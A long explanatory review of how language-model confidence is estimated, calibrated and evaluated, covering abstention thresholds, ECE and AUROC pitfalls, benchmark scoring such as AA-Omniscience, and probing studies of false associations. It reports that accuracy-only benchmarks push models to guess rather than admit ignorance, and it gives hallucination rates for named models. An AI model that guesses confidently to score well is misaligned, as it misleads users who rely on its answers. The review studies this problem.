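Often a user wants one answer or none. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) has a model abstain when its sampled answers agree too little, with a threshold that bounds the error rate. An error rate can be measured over all questions or only over those the system answers. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) limits the share of all questions that get a confident wrong answer, and points out that a system that always abstains would satisfy the limit. If the limit is 5%, so would a system that answers 100 questions out of 1,000 and gets 50 of those 100 wrong, although its error rate on the questions it answers is 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) controls this second rate.

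### How reliable does confidence have to be?

For some decisions, confidence only needs to correlate with reliability. An editor who has time to check 100 answers out of 1,000 should check the 100 with the lowest confidence, and needs only a good ranking to find them. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found that token probabilities rank answers well, with an AUROC of 0.84 on both trivia questions and grade-school mathematics, but are less suitable when the probabilities themselves have to be accurate.

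The ranking doesn't show whether 100 checks are too few. If a check costs $1 and an undetected mistake costs $10, as before, the editor should check every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The editor can't find that cutoff from a ranking, but with calibrated confidences they can check every answer below 0.9.

A correlation across whole datasets supports even fewer decisions. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, compute a score for a batch of unlabelled data. They label each case with the classifier's own answer if its confidence is above a threshold, and at random otherwise. The score measures how strongly training on these labels would change the classifier's last layer, and a higher score goes with lower accuracy. The score can show which of several datasets a classifier does worst on,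 but it doesn't identify the wrong answers within a dataset. Converting it into a percentage correct requires labels from at least some datasets. The method also assumes that mistakes occur mostly where confidence is low, and a confident but wrong answer of "Chicago" violates that assumption.

Calibration on average can hide poor calibration within a group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges should be right 95% of the time, and the doctor could meet this standard even if they were always wrong for patients under 25. If these patients make up 4% of the total and the ranges are right for 99% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 95%.

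A patient under 25 needs the 95% to hold for patients in that age group. Multicalibration is a demanding version of this requirement, in which confidence must be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. Rabanser and Papernot describe a result by Gollakota and colleagues that suggests a test for it, in which a developer trains a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's confidence does, that confidence is miscalibrated for some group of questions.

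| Grade of reliability | What holds | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Useful ranking | More confident answers are right more often | Which answers to check first |
| Calibration on average | Over all questions, answers given 0.9 are right 90% of the time | How many answers to check, and what mistakes will cost in total |
| Calibration within groups | The same is true of each chosen group, such as medical questions | Whether to rely on the model for that group |
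| Correct probability for each question | This particular answer has a 90% chance of being right | A single choice with high stakes |

### Why nobody can guarantee a probability for each question

Each of the doctor's patients would like a range that is right 95% of the time for someone exactly like them. Barber and colleagues describe earlier proofs that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average. When patients differ in continuous measurements, no two are exactly alike, so past data can't rule out that the next patient is an exception.

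Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of patients. A crude way to get it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Then at most 0.5% of all patients get a wrong range. Even if they all belong to one group that contains 10% of patients, only 5% of that group get a wrong range. But ranges with 99.5% coverage are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method gives narrower ranges if the guarantee has to cover every possible group of that size. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a limited class of groups in advance, such as groups of patients who are close to one another on some measure of similarity. The ranges then have to widen as the class of groups becomes more complex.

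Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a similar limit for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is right. Suppose a developer wants an interval around each confidence value that contains the true probability of a right answer 90% of the time, again without assumptions. If every answer had a 50% chance of being right, these intervals would have to be at least 0.9 wide on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. More labels wouldn't shrink them, because when no question occurs twice, the labels look the same whether every answer has a 50% chance of being right or half the answers are certain to be right and half certain to be wrong.

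This limit doesn't apply to calibration, which concerns averages over many questions. A developer can estimate those averages from labels. They can also get closer to individual probabilities by assuming that similar questions have similar chances of a right answer, but the result is only as good as the measure of similarity. If that measure comes from the model's activations, it may rate a right answer and a wrong one as similar.

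### What is possible without labels

Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled data alone can't determine a model's accuracy on new data. Someone who knew everything about the old data, and everything about the new data except the right answers, would still have to assume something about how the relation between questions and answers had changed.

In an invented example, half of a clinic's patients have flu. Among patients with flu, 90% cough, and among the others, 30% do. A classifier that diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs is right 80% of the time. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 60% to 78%, and no test results are in yet. If flu has spread but its symptoms are the same (label shift), 80% of patients now have it and the classifier's accuracy has risen to 86%. If coughs have become more common but each cough is as strong a sign of flu as before (covariate shift), accuracy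 has fallen to about 78%. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so they cannot show whether accuracy has risen or fallen.

Methods that estimate accuracy without new labels can work well when their assumptions hold. Garg and colleagues use old, labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. If the model was right on 80% of the old cases, 80% of them lie above the threshold. If only 65% of new cases do, the predicted accuracy is 65%. Across many shifts in images and text, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, though Garg and colleagues also prove that it must fail on some shifts.

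Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, do the same for calibration. They assume label shift, and give each old case in class y the weight

ω(y) = new share of class y ÷ old share of class y

The clinic can work out from the number of coughs that the share of patients with flu rose from 50% to 80%. Each patient with flu in the old data therefore counts 1.6 times, and each patient without flu counts 0.4 times. In the old data, 45% of all patients had flu and a cough, and 15% had a cough without flu. After weighting, these shares become 72% and 6%, so 92% of coughing patients now have flu. If the classifier still gives the old figure of 75%, its confidence is 17 percentage points too low.

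In tests that altered the mix of classes in sets of images, the method reliably estimated the calibration error, and its estimates improved when it was given the true class shares. For a language model, the two classes could be right and wrong answers. The assumption would then be that wrong answers look as they always did and only their number has changed. That assumption would fail on a topic that brings a new kind of mistake, such as a new set of false associations.

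Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, instead correct a strong but overconfident model by comparing it with a weaker one that they assume to be calibrated. In their example, two forecasters estimate the chance that an investment will double. The strong one gives 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. The weak one always gives 50%. Because their averages differ, they can't both be calibrated, so the strong one must be miscalibrated if the weak one is calibrated.

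The correction is the smallest change, measured by the Brier score, that removes the contradiction. Here it raises both numbers by 10 points, to 20% and 80%. If half of the investments double, this improves the Brier score by 0.01, no matter which ones they are.

Kong and colleagues call two models mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both of them calibrated, and prove that improvement can be guaranteed if and only if no such pattern exists. The strong model can be wrong even when the two are mutually calibrated. If it had predicted 30% and 70% when the true rates were 70% and 30%, it would still have agreed with the weak model on average, and nobody could have detected the mistake without labels.

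They tested the method on multiple-choice questions, using language models of about 8 billion parameters from three families. In each family, the instruction-trained model was the strong model and its base model was the weak one. The table gives ECE on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam-style questions.

| Model family | Before correction | After correction without labels | Temperature scaling with labels |
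|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

Accuracy hardly changed. Kong and colleagues attribute the weaker result for LLaMA to its base model, which gave low confidence to an unusually large share of its answers. They also show that the guarantee shrinks as the weak model's calibration error grows, and they suggest using a small labelled set to check which model is better calibrated. The method may be too slow for open-ended questions, which have many more possible answers.

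Other methods without labels also use the base model or the model's own outputs. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that the base model gives to the trained model's responses, and reports an ECE 43% lower on average than the best earlier methods without labels. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) trains a model further during use whenever the incoming questions change. This cut the ECE of four small models by 56–78%. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gets its training signal from several responses to the same question. If that signal rewards agreement, a model that answers "Chicago" every time would learn to be more confident in that answer.

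So developers can sometimes do the fitting without labels, but the researchers still needed the right answers in testing to measure each of these reductions in ECE.

### Labels that arrive late

The right answer often becomes known after the model has been used. A forecast can be checked once the event happens or fails to happen, and a company can ask experts to audit a sample of past answers. Xie and colleagues say that regularly labelling some current data is common practice, though slow and expensive.

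Suppose auditors check 200 randomly chosen answers that had a confidence of 0.9 and find that 164 are right. The measured accuracy is 82%, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The confidence was therefore too high, and the developer should refit it on the new labels. Gupta and colleagues extend their calibration guarantees to data that arrive in a stream like this.

Which answers a company audits matters as much as how many. If it checks only low-confidence answers, it may never discover that its model confidently places Obama's birth in Chicago. It should therefore also check some randomly chosen high-confidence answers, even though each check is unlikely to find a mistake. Forecasts have a similar problem, because questions about next week resolve long before questions about next year. A developer who uses the early results to adjust long-range forecasts is assuming that a given level of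 confidence is equally reliable for both.

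## How are confidence estimates tested, and what can the scores hide?

Evaluators test a confidence estimate by comparing it with a record of which answers were right. They usually summarise the comparison with two scores, expected calibration error (ECE) for calibration and AUROC for discrimination. Either score can look good when the confidence estimate is nearly useless. Neither score measures how many right answers users would lose by rejecting low-confidence answers.

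### From questions to ECE

The choice of questions affects the result. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual recall built by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. An automated agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources and rewrote or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The company also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough.

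Choosing hard questions helps tell strong models apart, but it distorts a test of calibration. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.8 and gets 800 of them right. If the evaluator then removes 400 questions as too easy, all of which the model got right, only 400 of the remaining 600 answers are right. The same confidence now looks 13 percentage points too high.

The evaluator next runs the model, labels its answers, sorts them into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and works out the accuracy in each bin. Here is an invented result for 100 answers, where the model used only two confidence values:

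| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.9 lies well below the diagonal because the model is overconfident at that level, and the point for 0.6 lies slightly above it because the model is underconfident there. A good diagram also shows how many answers are in each bin, since a point far from the diagonal may represent only three or four answers.

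ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, and part of the error may be chance. Accuracy measured on 40 answers has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the 5-point gap at 0.6 confidence could easily be noise. The 15-point gap at 0.9 confidence is much harder to explain as noise, because the standard error there is under 6 points.

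### AUROC and coverage

To compute AUROC, the evaluator pairs every right answer with every wrong one. With 71 right answers and 29 wrong ones, the example has 2,059 pairs. The right answer's confidence is higher in 630 pairs, the wrong answer's is higher in 390, and the other 1,039 are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC is therefore (630 + 519.5) ÷ 2,059, or 0.56, only a little better than guessing.

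Another way to measure the ranking is to plot accuracy against coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. At each level of coverage, the system answers the questions where its confidence is highest and refuses the rest. In the example, accuracy is 71% at full coverage and 75% when the system answers only the 60 questions with confidence 0.9. Refusing the other 40 avoids 14 mistakes but also withholds 26 right answers. A user can see this trade-off directly in the results, whereas an AUROC of 0.56 has no obvious practical meaning.

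### How bins change the result

If the evaluator had put the same 100 answers in a single bin, the average confidence would have been 0.78 and the accuracy 0.71. The ECE would have been 0.07 instead of 0.11, because the underconfidence at 0.6 would have cancelled part of the overconfidence at 0.9. Merging bins can hide miscalibration in this way but can't create it.

Narrow bins can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated because each bin holds few answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, accuracy in a bin will often differ from confidence by ten points or more through chance alone. The expected ECE is about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for 10,000 answers. An ECE of 0.10 is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the number of answers and bins. To estimate what a perfectly calibrated model would score on a test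 of the same size, the evaluator can randomly label each answer right or wrong, with the probability of "right" equal to the model's confidence, then compute the ECE and repeat the process many times.

The position of the bin edges also affects the ECE. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.499 and are all correct, and the other half have a confidence of 0.501 and are all wrong. The ECE is 0.501 if there is a bin edge at 0.5, but zero if a single bin runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Yet changing every confidence by 0.001, to exactly 0.5, would make the model perfectly calibrated.

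Smoothed ECE, introduced by Błasiok and Nakkiran, has no bin edges. An answer's signed error is 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus its confidence. For each confidence level, the evaluator averages the signed errors of answers with similar confidence, giving more weight to the closest ones. The score is the average size of these smoothed errors. In the last example, the errors at 0.499 and 0.501 cancel, so the score is close to zero. The method also includes a rule for choosing from the data how wide a range of confidence to average over.

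### Good scores from poor confidence

A constant forecast that matches the overall accuracy still gets a perfect calibration score after smoothing. If the model in the table had given all 100 answers a confidence of 0.71, its ECE would have fallen to zero and its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.5. Its Brier score would also have improved slightly, from 0.218 to 0.206, because the original confidence's poor calibration hurt the score more than its weak discrimination helped.

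ECE can also miss errors that cancel between groups. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 95 of 100 medical answers and 65 of 100 legal answers right, its ECE is zero because its overall accuracy is 80%. Computing ECE separately for each subject reveals the 15-point errors, but each result is noisier because it is based on fewer answers.

Mixing groups of questions can also inflate AUROC. Suppose a test contains 100 easy questions, where the model always reports 0.95 and gets 95 right, and 100 hard ones, where it always reports 0.3 and gets 30 right. Within each group the AUROC is 0.5, because every answer has the same confidence. Over the whole test it is 0.85. The user can use the confidence scores to identify the hard questions, but not to find the 5 mistakes among the easy ones. If a company bought this system and its customers asked only one of these kinds of question,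 the scores would be no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Wrong labels and disputed ones

These scores are reliable only if the labels are correct. Large tests usually use another language model, called a grader, to label the answers. Jackson and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than the other models they tried. The grader compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the correct heating value of coal coke is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

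A grader's mistakes matter most when the model is very accurate. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, with a confidence of 0.99 on every right answer and 0.5 on every wrong one. Its true AUROC is 1. If the grader rejects 50 of the right answers, perhaps because of unusual wording, it records 100 wrong answers, half of which are actually right. The grader has misjudged only 5% of the answers, but the measured AUROC falls to 0.75. When a strong model has a disappointing AUROC, evaluators should therefore check a sample of its supposed mistakes by hand.

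The reverse can happen if the grader has no reference answer and shares the model's false associations. It may then accept "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, and the test will record a confident mistake as a correct answer given with justified confidence.

Some questions have no single right answer. If 60 people out of 100 think one sentence follows from another, an evaluator who keeps only the majority view will label "it follows" as correct. A model that gives this answer with 95% confidence then looks well calibrated, even though 40 people disagree.

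*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured the effect on two datasets that preserve such disagreements. One has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and the other has 100 human judgments for each of many sentence pairs. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary data with a single label per case, and a second to the full spread of human judgments on half of the test cases. On the other half, the single-label temperature gave a worse Brier score against the human judgments than the second did in all nine setups. The gap was 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs and 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs. Isotonic regression gave similar results.

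The usual score, ECE measured against majority labels, can lead an evaluator to reject a temperature that better matches the spread of human views. For DistilBERT, a small language model, the second temperature worsened this score from 0.091 to 0.130 on one group of sentence pairs, but improved the Brier score against the spread of human views from 0.184 to 0.140.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of single labels, though, because the second temperature was fitted on the same kind of cases as the test. For DistilBERT on the other group of sentence pairs, the single-label temperature gave an ECE of 0.241 even against the majority labels, compared with 0.041 for the second temperature. The single-label temperature was therefore a poor fit for these cases with either set of labels, which must explain some of the 0.134 gap. The models were also small, with at most 340 million parameters.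 Single labels are a problem for questions such as whether a contract clause is fair, but hardly for questions about birthplaces.

### The price of fewer mistakes

Even with good labels and excellent calibration, a system may have to discard many right answers to avoid wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right. Right answers tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones, but their scores overlapped a good deal. After isotonic regression, calibration was nearly perfect, with a smoothed ECE of 0.014, and the AUROC was 0.71. To cut wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%, the simulated system had to discard 52% of its right answers.

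For 1,000 questions, refusing the low-confidence ones reduces wrong answers from 250 to 50, but it also reduces right answers from 750 to 360, a loss of 52%. The other 590 questions are refused. Refusing questions at random until only 50 wrong answers remained would have lost 80% of the right answers, so the confidence estimates helped, but the loss was still large. Yona and colleagues put the loss at about 28% with an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only once the AUROC reaches 0.95.

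The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the system refuses. Of the 410 answers that users still receive, 12% are wrong. Under the same simulated distributions, reducing that 12% to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers. The 97% is only a rough estimate because it depends on the highest confidence values, where the shape of an invented distribution matters most.

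Yona and colleagues report that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Their examples include an average of 0.79 for a consistency method across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a best result of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on writing biographies. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The simulation also assumes a particular shape of overlap, and two systems with the same AUROC can have different losses at the same target. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of right answers against wrong ones instead of reporting ECE or AUROC alone.

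The curve also helps readers judge claims of progress. A developer can reduce mistakes by making a model refuse more often, but this only moves the model along its existing curve. A better model gives more right answers for the same number of wrong ones.

### Has any model escaped the trade-off?

Yona and colleagues found that none of the leading models they compared combined high accuracy with few errors on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most models answered nearly everything and made many mistakes, while the more careful ones withheld some correct answers. Results on the AA-Omniscience benchmark have since changed considerably.

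That benchmark tests models without search or other tools, and tells them to answer only if they are confident. It has two scores besides accuracy:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially right + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among those it didn't get right.

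When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best model had a net score of 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues noted that a model that refused every question would have come fourth. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its "max" setting led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Version 1.1 has a different set of questions, but Artificial Analysis made it by removing questions that had become too easy, which would tend to lower scores.

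Fable's net score is 12 points below its accuracy, so it got 12% of all questions wrong. On another 9%, it gave an answer that was only partly right or declined to answer. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 57% of the 21% of questions it didn't get right.

Fable has learned many facts, but when it lacks one it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time. This fits Yona and colleagues' argument that models have improved mainly by learning more facts, and much less by recognising which facts they lack.

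Google's Gemini 4 models are a harder case for that argument. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 28 October 2026) compares several models on version 1.1. The shares of wrong answers in the table and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
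| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |

Carbon got 58% of these hard questions right and about 5% wrong. In the simulation, a system with the same share of wrong answers got 36% right. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the simulated system started at 75% accuracy, and nobody knows how accurate Carbon would be if it had to answer everything. The benchmark doesn't record what a model would have answered when it declines. If Carbon's accuracy were also 75%, it would have lost about 23% of its right answers by declining, less than half the share the simulated system lost.

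There is some evidence that Google's models lose accuracy by declining questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon scored 50% for accuracy on the earlier question set, 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older and far weaker model overall. The most likely explanation is that Argon declined some questions it would have got right.

The change from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 looks like movement along a tradeoff between answering more questions and making fewer errors. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Right and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score didn't change.

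### Reading a hallucination rate

A low hallucination rate can come from good judgment or from answering very little. On the December leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on its "medium" setting and LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, at 8%. LFM3-1.7B's rate is far below Fable's 57%, but that alone doesn't make the smaller model more reliable. A model that got 5% of questions right and 7.6% wrong would have a hallucination rate of 8%, and so would one that got 60% right and 3.2% wrong. Most of the first model's answers would be wrong, compared with 5% of the second's.

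The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 40 it didn't get right, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still makes 10 mistakes, but its rate doubles to 50%. This partly explains the high rates of very knowledgeable models, so it is useful to also report the share of all questions answered wrongly.

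Comparisons should also use the same settings and the same version of the test. Carbon's rate was 11% at the "high" setting and 4% at "medium". Argon's was 15% on the earlier question set and 4% on version 1.1.

### Why tests can encourage guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to guess, since even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Consider two models that each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One declines to answer the other 400. The other model guesses on those 400 and gets 40 right, so it scores 64% instead of 60% despite giving 360 wrong answers. Developers who train and select their models on such scores will tend to end up with models that guess.

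Jackson and colleagues designed the net score as a remedy. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the careful model scores 60 and the guesser 28. In general, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs λ points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above

λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the threshold is 50%. A model that followed this rule perfectly would still give many answers that were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. That may suit a quiz, but not a user for whom a mistake would do serious harm. A 90% threshold requires a penalty of nine points, which changes the order of the models in the October table. Argon would come first with about 29, Carbon would have about 16, and Opus 5.5 would have about −90. The models might have declined more questions if they had been told about the harsher penalty. The best model therefore depends on how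 harmful a mistake would be for the user.

Combining scores can create new problems. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that declined every question would get 5 of these 15 points. A very knowledgeable model can also lose points by answering more questions correctly. With 79% right, 12% wrong and 9% neither, Fable would score about 10.04 points. If it then correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, its accuracy would rise, but so would its hallucination rate, and its total would fall to 10.00.

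## Do internal confidence signals track truth or the strength of recall?

Researchers have found that in small open models, internal confidence signals mostly track how strongly the model recalls something, and only weakly whether it is true. When a model has no information about a person and guesses, its activations differ from those of correct recall, so a detector can catch most of the guesses. But when a strong false association leads the model to a wrong answer, its activations closely resemble those of correct recall.

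The most direct evidence comes from Cheang and colleagues, who first posted their results in October 2025.

### Sorting mistakes by where they come from

The test used 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, on two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each prompt asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The test left out questions about places because a correct answer could be a city, a state or a country, so the Obama example illustrates the theory but isn't part of the test.

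Cheang and colleagues tested whether each wrong answer came from something the model had stored about the person. During recall, attention carries that information from the person's name to the last token, so they blocked this attention and compared the model's predictions before and after. If the predictions hardly changed, the name had little effect on the answer.

They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If P is the distribution over next tokens before blocking, Q the distribution afterwards and M the average of the two, then

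JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M)

Suppose only two answers are possible. If blocking the name cuts the probability of the model's answer from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. If it cuts the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the divergence is only 0.005.

The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it count as false associations, and those below it as unsupported guesses.

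| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| False associations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unsupported guesses | 7,381 | 7,655 |

False associations made up 16% of LLaMA's mistakes, but a lower threshold would have raised that share. The threshold is an average, so some correct answers fall below it too. A mistake labelled as an unsupported guess may have depended on the name as much as those correct answers did.

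### What the detectors missed

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different signals separate each kind of mistake from correct answers. They trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each, repeating this with five random splits. They also tested the answer's token probability, the person's monthly Wikipedia page views, and the consistency of five sampled answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA.

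| Signal | False associations | Unsupported guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Output consistency | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Token probability is no better than chance at detecting false associations. The best probe improves on it, but not by enough to rely on. With its cutoff at 0.5, the probe caught 60% of false associations and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unsupported guesses, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers.

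An overall score would hide this failure, because AUROC over all mistakes is a weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind. At LLaMA's proportions, token probability would score about 0.80 overall, although it can't detect one in six mistakes. Calibration wouldn't reveal it either, since a readout could assign a confidence of 0.71 to all of LLaMA's correct answers and false associations and still be calibrated on average.

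Training a model to decline ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unsupported guesses and to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts it had got right. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unsupported guesses, but only 28% of those that had led to false associations. That was about as often as it refused prompts it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). When they trained it to refuse false associations instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to them.

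They explain this by how much the activations vary from person to person. With an unsupported guess, little information about the person reaches the last token, so its activations mostly reflect the wording of the prompt and are similar across people. With correct answers and false associations, stored information pulls the activations in a different direction for each person. In a late layer, the average cosine similarity (1 means two patterns point the same way) was about 0.5 among unsupported guesses and 0.2 within each of the other two groups. A model can therefore learn to recognise unsupported guesses by a shared pattern that false associations lack.

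### Why false associations cluster on well-known people

A model can only make a false association if it has stored something about the person, and it stores more about people who appear often in its training text. Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often that happens. Here are LLaMA's answers for the least and most viewed people:

| People | Correct | False associations | Unsupported guesses |
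|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The activations at the name fit this explanation. In the middle layers, they were about 5% smaller for unsupported guesses than for correct answers, but about the same size for false associations as for correct answers.

Fame makes both correct answers and false associations more common. There were about four correct answers for every false association among the most viewed people and about five among the least viewed, although the second ratio is rough because the percentages are so small. A person's fame therefore suggests that the model has something to recall, but is a poor guide to whether it will recall the right thing.

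This matters because many users ask about famous people. False associations account for about 1% of mistakes on the least viewed people but 29% on the most viewed. A company that tests its confidence estimates on obscure names could conclude that they work well and then find that they miss many of the mistakes its customers see.

### How much of the result is built in?

The sorting rule partly guarantees the similarity it was meant to investigate. It selects mistakes that depend heavily on the name, as correct recall does, so attention from the name unsurprisingly matters equally in both. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two other interventions as independent evidence. They separately corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token, one layer at a time. Both changed the predictions strongly for correct answers and false associations, but much less for unsupported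 guesses.

That only partly answers the objection. An answer that changes when the route from the name is blocked will usually also change when the information at the start of that route is corrupted. The test on the last token is less closely related to the sorting rule, so it is stronger evidence.

The good results on unsupported guesses may also be partly due to how those guesses were selected. They were chosen because the name mattered little, so a probe could separate them from correct answers just by detecting how much the name matters.

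The poor results on false associations are better evidence, because the rule doesn't guarantee them. The rule selects for dependence on the name, but the activations could still have differed in some other way that marks the truth, and probes trained on correctness labels could have detected that difference. They detected a small one. The best probe's AUROC was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), well above chance. The two kinds of recall overlap heavily in LLaMA's activations but are not identical, and a probe with more training data might separate them better.

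How far the result extends is less clear. The two models are small, and in the detection tests they completed sentences, which leaves little room for an answer like "I don't know". All four types of fact concern people. Cheang and colleagues did not test stated confidence or models that reason in writing before they answer.

### The familiar-name circuit

Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals to answer questions about unfamiliar names to a circuit that makes the model decline by default, unless features for a known entity switch the circuit off. Claude therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name.

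The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, or suppressed the features for unknown names, Claude quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

The same failure can happen without interference. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. The features indicated that the name was familiar, which doesn't establish that Claude knew of a paper Karpathy had written. Once the circuit for declining is off, the model gives the most plausible answer it can, and the wording may not show that the answer is a guess.

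The fact is missing here rather than wrong, so this isn't quite a false association, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Karpathy's name steers the model towards famous papers on neural networks, so blocking attention from the name would probably change the answer a lot. The rule that Cheang and colleagues used might then classify the answer as a false association.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) independently supports the basic mechanism. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler directions, and found directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name. Strengthening these directions could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The directions also interfered with the attention that carries a person's attributes to the last token, the same route that Cheang and colleagues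 blocked. They came from a base model but also controlled refusals in its chatbot version, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

Anthropic says the method behind its account captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what the method shows may be an artefact of the tools.

### Answers about names no model could know

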